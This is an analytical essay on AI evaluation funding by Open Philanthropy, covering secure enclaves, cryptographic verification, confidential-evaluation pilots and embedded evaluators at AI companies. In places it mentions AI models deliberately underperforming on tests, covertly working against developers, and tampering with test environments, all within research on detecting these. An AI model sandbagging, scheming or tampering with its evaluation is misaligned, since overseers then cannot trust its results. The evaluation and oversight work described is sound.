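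A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer in which programs run out of sight of the computer's owner. Trask, Messing and colleagues explain how two organisations that don't trust each other can use one:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature comes from a genuine chip.
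2. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. The key stays inside the hardware, so the cloud company that owns the computer sees only scrambled data, even if its engineers inspect the memory directly.
3. As each layer of software loads, the system computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the software changes. The chip signs the list of fingerprints, and this signed list is called an attestation.
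4. Each party compares the fingerprints with those of software it trusts. This works only if the software is open to inspection and anyone can rebuild it and get the same fingerprint. Each party also supplies a fresh random number for the chip to include, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one.
5. The developer then sends the weights and the evaluator sends the questions, both over encrypted connections. The software runs the test, releases the agreed result and deletes the rest.

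Both sides usually also want to hide some of their code. The developer's program for running the model contains trade secrets, and the evaluator's grading method may too, but code that nobody has read could copy everything out of the enclave. Trask, Messing and colleagues point out that these programs consist of small, public operations, such as adding two grids of numbers. A party can hide parts of its code if the enclave guarantees that those parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

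An attestation lets both sides confirm which software ran, but it doesn't show that the weights the developer uploaded belong to the model its customers use. An evaluator could get some evidence of this by asking the uploaded model and the customers' model a few unimportant questions and comparing the answers.

NVIDIA says that enclaves slow its H100 chips by less than 5%. The slowdown may be larger for tests that look inside a model. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave hosting, reports that the think tank Pour Demain measured an overhead of 33–38% when running tools for inspecting a model's internals.

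Size is a bigger obstacle than speed. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80, so storing the model takes at least 13 chips. The chips have to exchange data constantly, and Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the timing of those exchanges could leak proprietary information about the model.

The guarantee fails if the cloud company and the chip maker collude, or if the secrets in the chips leak. Attackers have broken into earlier enclaves by making the chip malfunction or by working out secrets from side effects such as timing. Mistakes in the surrounding software are a more ordinary danger. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes an audit of a system that processes encrypted WhatsApp messages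 in enclaves so that even Meta, WhatsApp's owner, can't read them. The auditors found several flaws that broke this protection, and Meta then fixed them. They warn that any input missing from the fingerprint, or any missing check, can give an attacker a way in.

Testing an agent can also leak information, because any web searches it makes leave the enclave and reveal what the test is about. An evaluator could put a simulated internet inside the enclave, but the test would be only as realistic as the simulation. The call lists external tools among the open questions for every kind of verification.

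### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In an evaluation, the statement would be that the model with a certain fingerprint gave certain answers to certain questions. The process would go roughly like this:

1. Before the test, the developer publishes a fingerprint of the weights. It reveals nothing about them, but the developer can't find another set that matches it.
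2. The evaluator sends the questions, and the developer runs the model and returns the answers.
3. The developer turns the whole computation into a system of equations that has a solution only if every step is correct. It then encodes the solution as a polynomial, in a form that hides the weights.
4. The evaluator checks the polynomial at a random point.

The evaluator can check the proof quickly, however long the computation took, because checking one point is enough. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so if the evaluator picks the point at random from q possibilities, a false proof passes with probability at most d/q. With d = 10¹² and q = 10⁷⁷, that is at most one in 10⁶⁵.

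This method doesn't require trusting a chip maker. It protects the model but not the test, because the developer reads the questions. A developer could also run the model many times and prove only the most convenient answer, unless the evaluator sets the random numbers that the model uses to choose its words. A valid proof shows only that the model gave those answers, so evaluators can't use it to tell whether the model deliberately did badly.

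Proofs take too long to be practical for large models. zkLLM, a proof system from 2024 that the call cites, took just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, a trillion-parameter model would need about 19 hours per run. Proving one run for each of LAB-Bench's 2,457 questions would then take one machine more than five years.

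Open Philanthropy asks what statistical claims auditors can make by sampling, which would greatly reduce the computing time needed for proofs. For example, the developer could commit to all of its answers before the evaluator picks 60 at random and requests proofs only for those. If the developer has faked 5% of the answers, the chance that the sample contains no fakes is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. So 60 valid proofs give the evaluator about 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the answers are fake. At 19 hours each, the proofs would take one machine 48 days, or 60 machines less than a day.

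### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The evaluator encrypts the questions and sends them to the developer. The developer runs its model on the encrypted text and gets encrypted answers, which only the evaluator can read.

In a toy example, the evaluator wants to hide the numbers 3 and 4, so it multiplies each by a secret key, 7, and sends 21 and 28. The developer's secret weights are 5 and 2, and it returns 5 × 21 + 2 × 28 = 161. The evaluator divides by 7 and gets 23, which is 5 × 3 + 2 × 4. Neural networks do a huge number of weighted sums like this one.

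Anyone could break the toy version, so real schemes add random noise to the encrypted numbers. The noise grows with each operation, and the computer has to reduce it before it corrupts the answer, a step that is slow. The steps in a neural network that aren't weighted sums usually need approximations, so the encrypted model's answers can differ slightly from the original's.

Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, this protects the test as well as the weights. But the evaluator can't tell which model produced the answers, so a developer could substitute a weaker one to get reassuring results. Adding a zero-knowledge proof would prevent this, but it would require proving a computation that is already extremely slow.

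Thor, a system published in 2025, took about ten minutes on one graphics chip to run a short text through BERT-base, a 2018 language model with about 110 million parameters. A trillion-parameter model is about 9,000 times larger, so the same text would take roughly two months at that rate. *FESC* (2026) proposes using a different kind of network, a state-space model, for private work on long texts, but an evaluator can't swap the network because the purpose is to test the one the developer built.

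### OpenMined's two pilots

Enclaves are the only one of these techniques with low enough overhead to use on a commercial model today. The nonprofit OpenMined has organised two trials of them and develops PySyft, open-source software that lets organisations submit code, and inspect and approve each other's, before an enclave runs it. The request for proposals cites the first trial as useful earlier work.

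OpenMined ran that trial in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. The trial used GPT-2, an old open model, in place of an Anthropic model, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of the institute's confidential questions. The enclave used an H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud.

Each organisation put its asset on its own server, next to a fake version in the same format. A researcher wrote the test using the fakes, and both sides reviewed and signed the code. The enclave then received the real assets, ran the test and shut down. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report that agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Waiting for the machines took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%. Some participants wanted something as simple as the padlock icon that marks a secure website.

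The trial showed that two organisations could complete the procedure, but it protected nothing of value. The researcher could also see the model's full design, which didn't matter for GPT-2 but would for a commercial model. The trial also gives little indication of costs at scale, because it involved only five questions to a tiny model.

The second pilot used real confidential material. Google DeepMind announced it on 27 August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's small, fast models, on unpublished questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark built by the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the model on its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

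*Double Blind Evals*, a November 2026 technical report by Trask, Messing and colleagues, describes an enclave in Google's cloud with one H100 and an Intel processor that encrypts its memory. The AILuminate questions came from a reserve that no model had processed, and covered hazards such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers in its run.

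Three limitations weaken the guarantee considerably. AVERI could not inspect or check all of the code, because that would have required Google to run Gemini using only open-source components. The team judged this too big an engineering job for the project, and AVERI knowingly accepted the limitation. Outsiders can't rebuild some of the enclave's software to check its fingerprint, because building it requires private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

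Google was the developer, the cloud provider and the verifier, as well as the party that wasn't supposed to see the questions. Isaac and colleagues write that Google "cannot see" the evaluator's prompts, but this depended on trusting Google not to have put a leak in the code, which nobody else could inspect. It was still an improvement on sending the questions through an API, where an ordinary log file can leak them. Using another company's cloud would remove one of Google's roles, and the 2024 pilot had already shown that a third party can host the enclave.

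Trask, Messing and colleagues give no scores, running times or number of questions, and the overhead of less than 5% that they cite comes from NVIDIA rather than from the pilot. Flash-Lite ran on a single chip, so the pilot did not test for leaks that might arise between many chips. As in 2024, they found that the main bottleneck was people, who had to negotiate legal agreements and review code.

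The pilot also didn't measure dangerous capabilities, the subject of the 2025 call. AILuminate tests whether a model gives harmful replies to single prompts, which is much easier to run in an enclave than a test of an agent that works for hours with tools. The report speculates that enclaves could help with tests of highly capable hacking models, because a model that tampered with its test environment would change the fingerprint and halt the test. This is doubtful, because the report describes a system that measures each layer of software as it loads, and the system would have to keep measuring to catch a change the model made later.

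Despite these gaps, the pilot is the clearest progress on the verifiable auditing that the call asked for. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* credits Coefficient Giving's support over several years with taking the work from early prototypes to this point, and thanks Brewer and Lawsen.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An enclave helps evaluators who already know what to test, but not those who need to watch a training run or ask an engineer why it went wrong. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same, with "employee level" access.

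Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) followed six days later. It describes evaluators who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, so that they can observe models during training, follow decisions and speak directly to staff. The first partner was the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years.

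Accenture was a questionable choice. Anthropic was to fund its work directly, and the two already ran a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, had cited the standard cautionary example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron and ignored signs of fraud. METR accepts no payment from the companies but uses the model access they provide.

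On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed a voluntary White House accord, pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". This is a much weaker promise than giving evaluators employee-level access. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), evaluators described a lopsided relationship with the companies they assess, with no uniform rules to protect them.

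The next dispute was about publication. Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published. They feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees observe evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. These are reasonable precautions for a company trying to reach SL-3, but an employee is less likely to speak frankly to an evaluator while a colleague is listening.

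Both companies qualified or disputed this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek to approve the full text, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

Anthropic was the first to act. Its *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, was also an evaluator.

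On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR is to examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire analyses models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research investigates whether models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months.

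NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes researchers who said this fell well short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

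In the newsletter article *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations and the value of their projects, but argues that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention the September pledge. He is right about the pledge, and the difference matters because an assessor with a defined question and set of files can answer that question, but will probably miss problems that nobody thought to include. Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers of its reports should at least be able to tell what it wasn't allowed to see.

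## Grants that followed the call

OpenMined's latest grant may not have come from the 2025 call, although its enclave trials look like a direct result of it. Open Philanthropy had been funding OpenMined since 2022 and paid for similar work through several channels at once, so a grant's subject and date don't show which channel it came through.

Good Ventures publishes short descriptions of Open Philanthropy's grants, and many of them name the request for proposals that led to the grant. Two grants, worth $5.3 million together, have descriptions that name the 2025 call. Counting only these probably misses some grants that came from the call, but it is unlikely to include any that didn't.

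### UC Berkeley and Stanford

The University of California, Berkeley, received the larger grant, $3,390,000 over three years, which is more than any known grant under the 2023 call. According to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark* (2025), the computer scientist Dawn Song will lead work on a benchmark of how well LLMs can carry out cyberattacks across the full kill chain. The drafters of the request had asked for almost exactly this kind of benchmark.

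Testing the whole chain matters because errors compound. Suppose an attack has seven stages and an agent has an 80% chance of succeeding at each. The agent will score 80% on a benchmark that tests the stages separately, but will complete the whole attack only 21% of the time (0.8⁷). If it can retry each stage once without the target noticing, its chance per stage rises to 96% and its chance of completing the attack to 75%. So the danger depends heavily on whether the target detects failed attempts, which a set of separate puzzles doesn't measure. Good Ventures doesn't say whether Song's benchmark will include defenders, or whether it will compare scores with what particular attackers can do, as Open Philanthropy wanted.

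Three years is a long time to build a test that is supposed to give warning. The grant dates from June 2025, so the work would end in mid-2028, but OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had crossed its "Critical" cybersecurity threshold only fifteen months after the award. Song's team can publish parts of the benchmark early, and the benchmark could still be useful for testing weaker models that catch up later.

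The other grant funds research on evaluation itself. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Robust AI benchmarks* describes an award of $1,922,145 over two years for Tatsunori Hashimoto to develop AI capability measures that are more robust to "factors such as style and scale". Good Ventures' *Grants Database* also dates this grant to June 2025.

Good Ventures doesn't define either factor. Style probably means features such as length, formatting and a confident tone, which can sway a grader without making an answer more correct. Suppose a judge compares two models that each get 60% of questions right, independently. On 52% of questions, both are right or both are wrong. If the judge always prefers a right answer to a wrong one, but otherwise picks the more polished model 70% of the time, the polished model wins 24% + 0.7 × 52%, or about 60% of comparisons, and looks clearly better even though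 the two are equally accurate. Scale is harder to interpret, and could refer to the size of the models or of the tests.

Coefficient Giving's page for the call also lists earlier work on how a prompt's style affects a model's performance. One paper shows that LLMs are highly sensitive to formatting changes that don't alter a prompt's meaning. Another, *State of What Art?*, concludes that testing with a single prompt is unreliable and proposes using many. The funder was most interested in using such research to find a model's best possible performance.

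The drafters already knew of both professors. Hashimoto had co-written the paper the call recommends on predicting one ability from others, and according to Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — LLM-Generated Research Ideation Benchmark*, he had led an $880,000 project under the 2023 call. Song had co-written a policy proposal, cited in the call, on how little researchers understand about AI models. Anyone could apply, so it is a little disappointing that the only two grants that clearly came from the call went to established professors whose work it cites. But two grants are far too few to show a preference, and a funder would naturally cite leading experts in the fields it wants to support.

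### How many grants the count misses

In November 2025, the newest entries in Good Ventures' database were from June, the month of the Berkeley and Stanford awards. June was less than three months after applications closed, which is early for grants from this call, and any later grants would not yet have appeared in the database.

Later awards are quite likely. In Good Ventures' records, Daniel Kang's grant under the 2023 call came nine months after that call closed. A similar delay would put some of the 2025 call's grants in early 2026.

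Open Philanthropy published a total for each of its 2023 calls when it closed them. The page for the 2025 call had no total in July 2026, fifteen months after the deadline. According to the page, applications had closed, but the funder would review them and aim to respond within two weeks, so the page may have been out of date. The missing total is not evidence that the funder spent little.

A total would not identify all the recipients anyway, and about a quarter of the 2023 benchmark money remains untraced.

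### Similar grants from other sources

Several other awards from 2025 fit the call's subject, but some fall outside the range of $200,000 to $5 million per grant that Open Philanthropy had set, which makes it doubtful that they came from the call.

| Recipient and purpose | Amount | Date | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, secure enclaves for testing models | $10,943,400 | June 2025 | No call named, over the maximum |
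| RAND, methods and tests for dangerous capabilities | $10 million | September 2025 | No call named, over the maximum |
| Palisade Research, general support | $1,843,463 | May 2025 | No call named, not for a specific project |
| University of Illinois, zero-knowledge proofs | $615,000 | February 2025 | Credited to a call on AI governance |
| Daniel Kang, hacking benchmarks | $265,000 | April 2025 | Credited to the 2023 call |
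| SecureBio, human scores on a virology test | $37,000 | March 2025 | Under the minimum |

OpenMined's grant is the hardest to classify. It came in the same month as the two clear ones, and Good Ventures says it supports two years of work on using secure enclaves and OpenMined's PySyft software to evaluate frontier models. That work closely matches the call's third funding area. OpenMined also thanked Brewer and Lawsen when it announced its trial with Google DeepMind.

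OpenMined's grant is more than twice the call's maximum, and Good Ventures presents it as following earlier support. The funder was most likely expanding a project it already knew well, perhaps with the same staff. OpenMined might still have applied through the call, since a funder can exceed its own maximum, but nothing in Good Ventures' description suggests that it did.

Counting the OpenMined grant would raise the call's known total to $16.3 million, with two-thirds of that for outside access. The call has no other known grant for outside access.

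Open Philanthropy was interested in access to AI systems before its 2023 and 2025 calls. It first supported OpenMined in April 2022. In September 2023 it added $6 million for software to give outside researchers and auditors access to advanced AI systems while protecting privacy, security and intellectual property, according to its description of the grant. Neither of the 2023 calls, launched two months later, included such software, but the 2025 call did, 17 months after the grant.

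Open Philanthropy's 2023 and 2025 awards to OpenMined total $16.9 million, about two-thirds of what it spent on the whole 2023 benchmark call. Access was already a large part of its spending on evaluation, but most of the money for access went to OpenMined, which did not need a public call to get it.

Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* describes a grant to RAND of $10 million over three years for Canary, a project that develops advanced ways of evaluating AI systems, tests them for dangerous capabilities and shares the findings to inform policy. Trevor Levin, of the funder's AI governance and policy team, recommended the grant. There is no evidence that RAND applied through the 2025 call or the funder's general call on AI governance. Longterm Wiki's automatic check matched the recipient, amount and date to the funder's data, which is good evidence that the grant exists but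 doesn't show how RAND got it.

Kang's grants are easier to place, and they show that a grant's subject doesn't reliably indicate which call it came from. His hacking benchmarks would have suited the evaluations call's first funding area, and his work on zero-knowledge proofs would have suited the third. But Good Ventures' *University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign — Zero-knowledge Proofs for Secure AI Audits* (2025) attributes the zero-knowledge grant to a call on the responsible governance of AI and dates it to February 2025, the month the evaluations call opened. Open Philanthropy's list of AI grants includes another $680,000 for Kang's research on AI benchmarks, so he had several sources of support for this kind of work.

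Palisade Research studies how advances in hacking, deception and persuasion, all close to abilities on the call's list, could affect the risk of catastrophe. However, Good Ventures' *Palisade Research — General Support (2025)* (2025) describes a general grant, which follows earlier support from June 2024 and lets the organisation choose its own projects. The call asked applicants to propose specific ones.

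The SecureBio award is small, but it paid for something the call had encouraged. According to Good Ventures' *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025), SecureBio had previously compared AI models with individual virologists on its Virology Capabilities Test and wanted to measure how a group of experts would do. A model that beats a typical virologist might still lose to a team, whose members can correct each other and cover gaps in each other's knowledge. Open Philanthropy's list also includes $70,000 for improvements to FrontierMath. Both grants are well below the call's minimum.

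A $499,597 award to UC Berkeley in June 2025 for a "Study on Frontier Model Behavior" could also belong to the call, since its size and date fit. But the entry in Good Ventures' database describes the work only by its title, and "behavior" may refer to what models tend to do rather than what they are able to do, so it is safer not to count it.

In November 2025, the twenty newest entries in the database included thirteen grants for reducing risks from advanced AI, worth $29.2 million in total. The Berkeley and Stanford grants make up about 18% of that sum and OpenMined's about 37%. Most of the rest went to organisations working on policy, including $8.3 million to the Center for a New American Security.

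### Too many benchmarks, not enough of the rest

The only published evidence found so far on the balance of applications is a remark in Brewer's *Evals projects I'd like to see*, posted a week before the deadline. Brewer wrote that benchmarks had drawn many strong proposals, while access and the science of evaluation still had room. The remark is not very precise, because Brewer gave no numbers and was trying to attract more applicants in those two areas. People often apply in the last week, so the post may also have changed the balance.

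The imbalance is still plausible. A university group can build a benchmark without anyone's permission and publish a paper about it. Open Philanthropy had also spent $25 million through its 2023 call to encourage benchmark building, so more experienced teams were ready to propose another. Research on access often needs a company's cooperation, and some of it needs lawyers or security engineers, who are less likely to be looking for grants to improve AI tests.

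Brewer listed several technical problems that such applicants could work on, including checking which model is answering a question without seeing its weights, letting outsiders fine-tune a model safely, and hiding an evaluator's questions from the company that runs the model. Kang's research bears on the first problem and OpenMined's on the last. Neither appears to have been funded through the call, and Kang had his award before Brewer wrote the post, so the funder was apparently not relying on the call to find work on access.

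The less technical projects are harder to match with any grant. Brewer wanted a careful comparison of testing by AI companies, governments and trusted outsiders, including how each approach might fail and what legal protection it would need. Brewer also wanted standards for reporting test conditions, such as how much effort went into the prompts, which tools the model had and how long it could work. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation that could plausibly make the comparison, received $2.8 million in June 2025, but as general support.

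Eighteen months after the post, disputes over how embedded evaluators should work at Anthropic and OpenAI centered on very similar questions, and an agreed answer would have been useful. Work on one could have started in 2025 without a breakthrough in cryptography, so the lack of a matching grant is more surprising than the lack of an efficient zero-knowledge proof.

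## How the two calls differ and what the difference shows

Only two grants clearly came from the 2025 call, which is too few to show whether Open Philanthropy had changed its mind about what evaluations are for. The texts of the two calls are better evidence, and they differ on nearly every point that mattered to applicants.

| | 2023 call | 2025 call |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Help experts agree on how capable AI agents will soon be | Give governments, regulators and the public measurements they can act on |
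| Abilities of interest | Doing the work of whole professions, large-scale theft and destruction, faster R&D | AI R&D, mastery of unfamiliar contests, undermining human oversight, cyberoffense |
| Hardest tasks | A few hours or more for a typical expert | Ideally several days for a world-class expert |
| Scientific rigour | Exact reproducibility, objective grading and a large number of tasks are optional | Private test sets and full documentation of test conditions are compulsory |
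| Projects | Benchmarks, with results from a baseline agent | Benchmarks, research on evaluation, outside access |
| Grant size | $300,000 to $3 million | $200,000 to $5 million |
| Outside access to models | No place in the call | One of three funding areas |
| Time to apply | No deadline, closed after eight and a half months | About eight weeks |

The row on rigour exaggerates the change. In 2023, Cotra and her co-drafters accepted that the same agent might get different results on two runs of the same task, and the 2025 criteria still allow this if a benchmark's makers keep some tasks private, document how they tested and publish error bars. Open Philanthropy had also pointed applicants in 2023 to METR's task standard, a common format for sharing tasks between research groups, which the British institute was already using. So the funder cared about reuse from the start, but it didn't make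 good reporting a condition of a grant until 2025.

Both calls funded benchmarks for AI agents only, and for much the same reason. Nadeau and his colleagues wrote in *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs* that the ability to pursue goals autonomously "underlies most stories about AIs causing catastrophes". So the risk of catastrophe was already part of the case for funding agent benchmarks in 2023, even though jobs came first in the list of impacts.

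Both calls also required construct validity, but the construct changed. In 2023 a benchmark had to measure how much impact agents would have on the real world. In 2025 it had to measure whether an agent could carry out a particular threat. This made validity much easier to check, because a security expert can list the steps of a cyberattack and compare them with the benchmark's tasks, which nobody can do for "impact" in general.

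Graded scoring, one of the three Cs in 2023, became a bonus and an open research question in 2025. Open Philanthropy hadn't known in 2023 how to guarantee smooth scores, so it was sensible to pay someone to work on the problem instead of expecting every benchmark builder to solve it.

### From settling arguments to triggering decisions

These changes suggest that Open Philanthropy had come to see evaluations less as evidence in a dispute between experts and more as triggers for decisions. In 2023 it wanted benchmarks that would allow "researchers starting from very different places to come to much greater agreement". In 2025 it was more concerned with if-then commitments and other kinds of governance that "rely on accurate AI evaluations".

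This reading explains why the 2025 call has three funding areas. Suppose a company promises to protect its weights against state hackers before it trains a model that can run a whole cyberattack alone, and the security work takes a year. To keep its promise, the company needs a benchmark that shows when a model has the ability and a forecast that lets it start the work in time. It also needs somebody independent to check the result, because it loses money if the model has the ability.

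Changing an expert's mind requires much less than applying a threshold. A sceptical researcher can run a public benchmark on a public model, take as long as they like and become a little less sceptical with each result. Outsiders don't need access to the company's systems, and no particular score has to serve as the cutoff. This difference may also explain why graded scoring is no longer among the top priorities, since a threshold mainly requires a test that is accurate near the cutoff.

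One open question in the 2025 call fits this reading especially well. Open Philanthropy asked how anyone can be confident that high scores on tests of dangerous abilities "justify taking meaningful actions on safety", and suggested research on building agreement about "red lines" for releasing AI systems. The 2023 call has no similar question.

But in 2023 Open Philanthropy already intended the benchmarks to guide policy, though indirectly. One of the webinar slides reads: "Much regulatory (and self-regulatory) decision-making rests on capability evaluations." In the call itself, Open Philanthropy wrote that the right approach to safety, security and regulation depended on accurate forecasts of what AI could do. It hoped that policymakers would use a scientific consensus to set requirements in proportion to the risk.

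In its 2025 launch post, Open Philanthropy still listed disagreement about AI risk as one of three reasons why evaluations matter, and said that better evaluations could resolve some of it.

The two calls differ in how they expected tests to influence policy. In the 2023 call, experts would look at the benchmarks and come to agree, and policymakers would then act on their consensus. In the 2025 call, tests could influence policy without that consensus, because people who disagree about when a dangerous ability will arrive can still accept the same if-then commitment. Agreement between experts became a welcome side effect. The texts support this reading much better than the larger claim that the purpose changed.

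### Other explanations

Progress in AI would have forced Open Philanthropy to ask for harder tasks even if its purpose had stayed the same. In a call on technical AI safety that it ran at the same time, it judged that LLM agents could already match experts on some realistic, open-ended tasks that take people a few hours. The 2023 standard for the hardest tasks in a suite was also a few hours, so a benchmark built to that standard in 2025 might have been nearly saturated on release. Saturation does not explain, however, why the funder would start funding outside access.

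New users of evaluations explain that better. At the 2024 Seoul summit, sixteen companies made commitments, and a new network of government institutes promised to share information about capability evaluation. By the time the 2025 call opened, the British and American institutes had tested models before release with benchmarks from the 2023 call, and people who do this work soon find out how little access they have. Evaluations could still have become instruments for decisions under this explanation, but the cause would be outside the funder. Open Philanthropy may have wanted tests to guide decisions all along, and by 2025 there were more decisions that tests could inform.

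Comparing one call with one call also exaggerates how much the scope grew, because Open Philanthropy ran two in 2023. In the sister call, Open Philanthropy had asked for randomised trials, forecasts and collections of real cases of LLM use, and all of these return in 2025 in some form:

- Trials of whether AI makes workers faster became plans for trials of whether AI helps novices do dangerous things.
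- Forecasts of what AI would do to the world became forecasts of how models would score. Open Philanthropy pointed to prediction markets on questions such as whether an AI would pass 85% on FrontierMath before 2028.
- Cases "in the wild" had meant thousands of stories from ordinary users, perhaps gathered from Reddit. In 2025 the examples included Big Sleep, a Google project in which an AI system looks for unknown software vulnerabilities.

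Neither 2023 call covered research on outside access. Nor did they cover research on how abilities grow with scale and elicitation, apart from a suggestion that someone summarise existing extrapolations. These were the only topics in the 2025 call that were new to the funder's public calls on evaluation.

The 2025 call also dropped the sister call's requests for polls of LLM users, interviews with companies, revenue figures for AI products and an analysis of broad economic indicators such as real interest rates, which could show whether investors expected AI to change the economy. Together, the 2023 calls covered both the economic effects of AI and its dangers, while the 2025 call covered only the dangers. This narrowing is at least as large a change as the move towards decisions, and it is easier to document.

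Even this may reflect how staff divided the work. Open Philanthropy announced the evaluations call in a newsletter alongside its much bigger technical safety call, which had about $40 million to spend over five months on 21 research areas. The technical safety call covered tests of whether a model can hide dangerous behaviour, and "control evaluations", which check whether the safeguards around an AI system would hold if the system worked against its operators. The 2023 benchmark call had excluded tests of alignment, but by 2025 applicants with such projects could apply to the technical safety call.

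The general call on AI governance also overlapped with the new one. It listed if-then commitments, third-party audits and model evaluations among the subjects Open Philanthropy would fund. Kang's zero-knowledge grant came from that call in the month the evaluations call opened, so the governance call presumably opened earlier. Open Philanthropy's interest in commitments and audits therefore probably predates the evaluations call. The funder had also been paying OpenMined for access software since before either 2023 call.

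Different people drafted the two calls, which might explain a change of emphasis even if nobody changed their views. But Brewer and Lawsen, who drafted the 2025 call, thanked several colleagues for their input, including all three drafters of the 2023 call, Cotra, Juniewicz and Nadeau.

Brewer and Lawsen also recommended the 2023 call to applicants as useful earlier work that makes the case for hard evaluations. Open Philanthropy labelled the call "on hiatus" in that recommendation, although the call's own page described it as closed. The label may have been out of date. But Open Philanthropy would be unlikely to send applicants to the 2023 call if it had decided that its earlier approach was wrong.

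The public texts show that by February 2025 the funder was willing to justify a large call mainly by the needs of governance. It treated better tests, better science and outside access as parts of one problem, citing the need for all three to explain why evaluations were not ready for the role others expected them to play. It also still stood by the earlier case for hard benchmarks.

Comparing the two calls can't show why Open Philanthropy made these choices. There is no published statement that the 2023 benchmarks failed to change sceptics' minds, or that staff gave up on consensus as a result. In 2023 Open Philanthropy cited preliminary evidence that harder and more realistic benchmarks change people's minds. A follow-up on whether its own benchmarks did so would be very informative, and planning memos might show whether anyone checked.

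Internal records would also be the only way to tell whether if-then commitments affected which projects got money or only how the drafters explained the call. The budget for each area and reviewers' notes on rejected proposals would help. If reviewers turned down a strong benchmark because no company or government could act on its results, the purpose described in the call guided the funding. If they ranked proposals by difficulty and realism, as they would have under the 2023 criteria, the new purpose mostly changed the call's introduction.

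### Can a test support a decision?

Søren objected that company frameworks are "safety-washing" and that tests like Cybench and RE-Bench support no decision. This objection is central if Open Philanthropy did expect evaluations to trigger decisions. Open Philanthropy replied in part that running these evaluations won't tell anyone exactly what to do, but that developers and policy proposals already use them as inputs, and that they provide some evidence about the risk of catastrophe.

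This claim fits poorly with the rest of the reply. The best evidence that anyone used the tests was that companies used them in their safety frameworks, but the post's author had just said that the quality of those frameworks was not very relevant.

Søren's claim can be made precise by saying that a test supports a decision if at least one possible result would change what the decision-maker does. In the earlier invented example, 10% of models are dangerous and a tester can use an easy test or a hard one. A permissive regulator halts a release if the chance of danger is above 25%, and a cautious one halts it above 3%.

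| What the regulator knows | Chance of danger | Permissive regulator | Cautious regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test result | 10% | Release | Halt |
| Model passes the easy test | 18% | Release | Halt |
| Model fails the easy test | 0.2% | Release | Release |
| Model passes the hard test | 85% | Halt | Halt |
| Model fails the hard test | 5% | Release | Halt |

The permissive regulator releases the model whatever happens on the easy test, so only the hard test can change their decision. The cautious regulator halts the release unless the model fails the easy test, and the hard test makes no difference to them.

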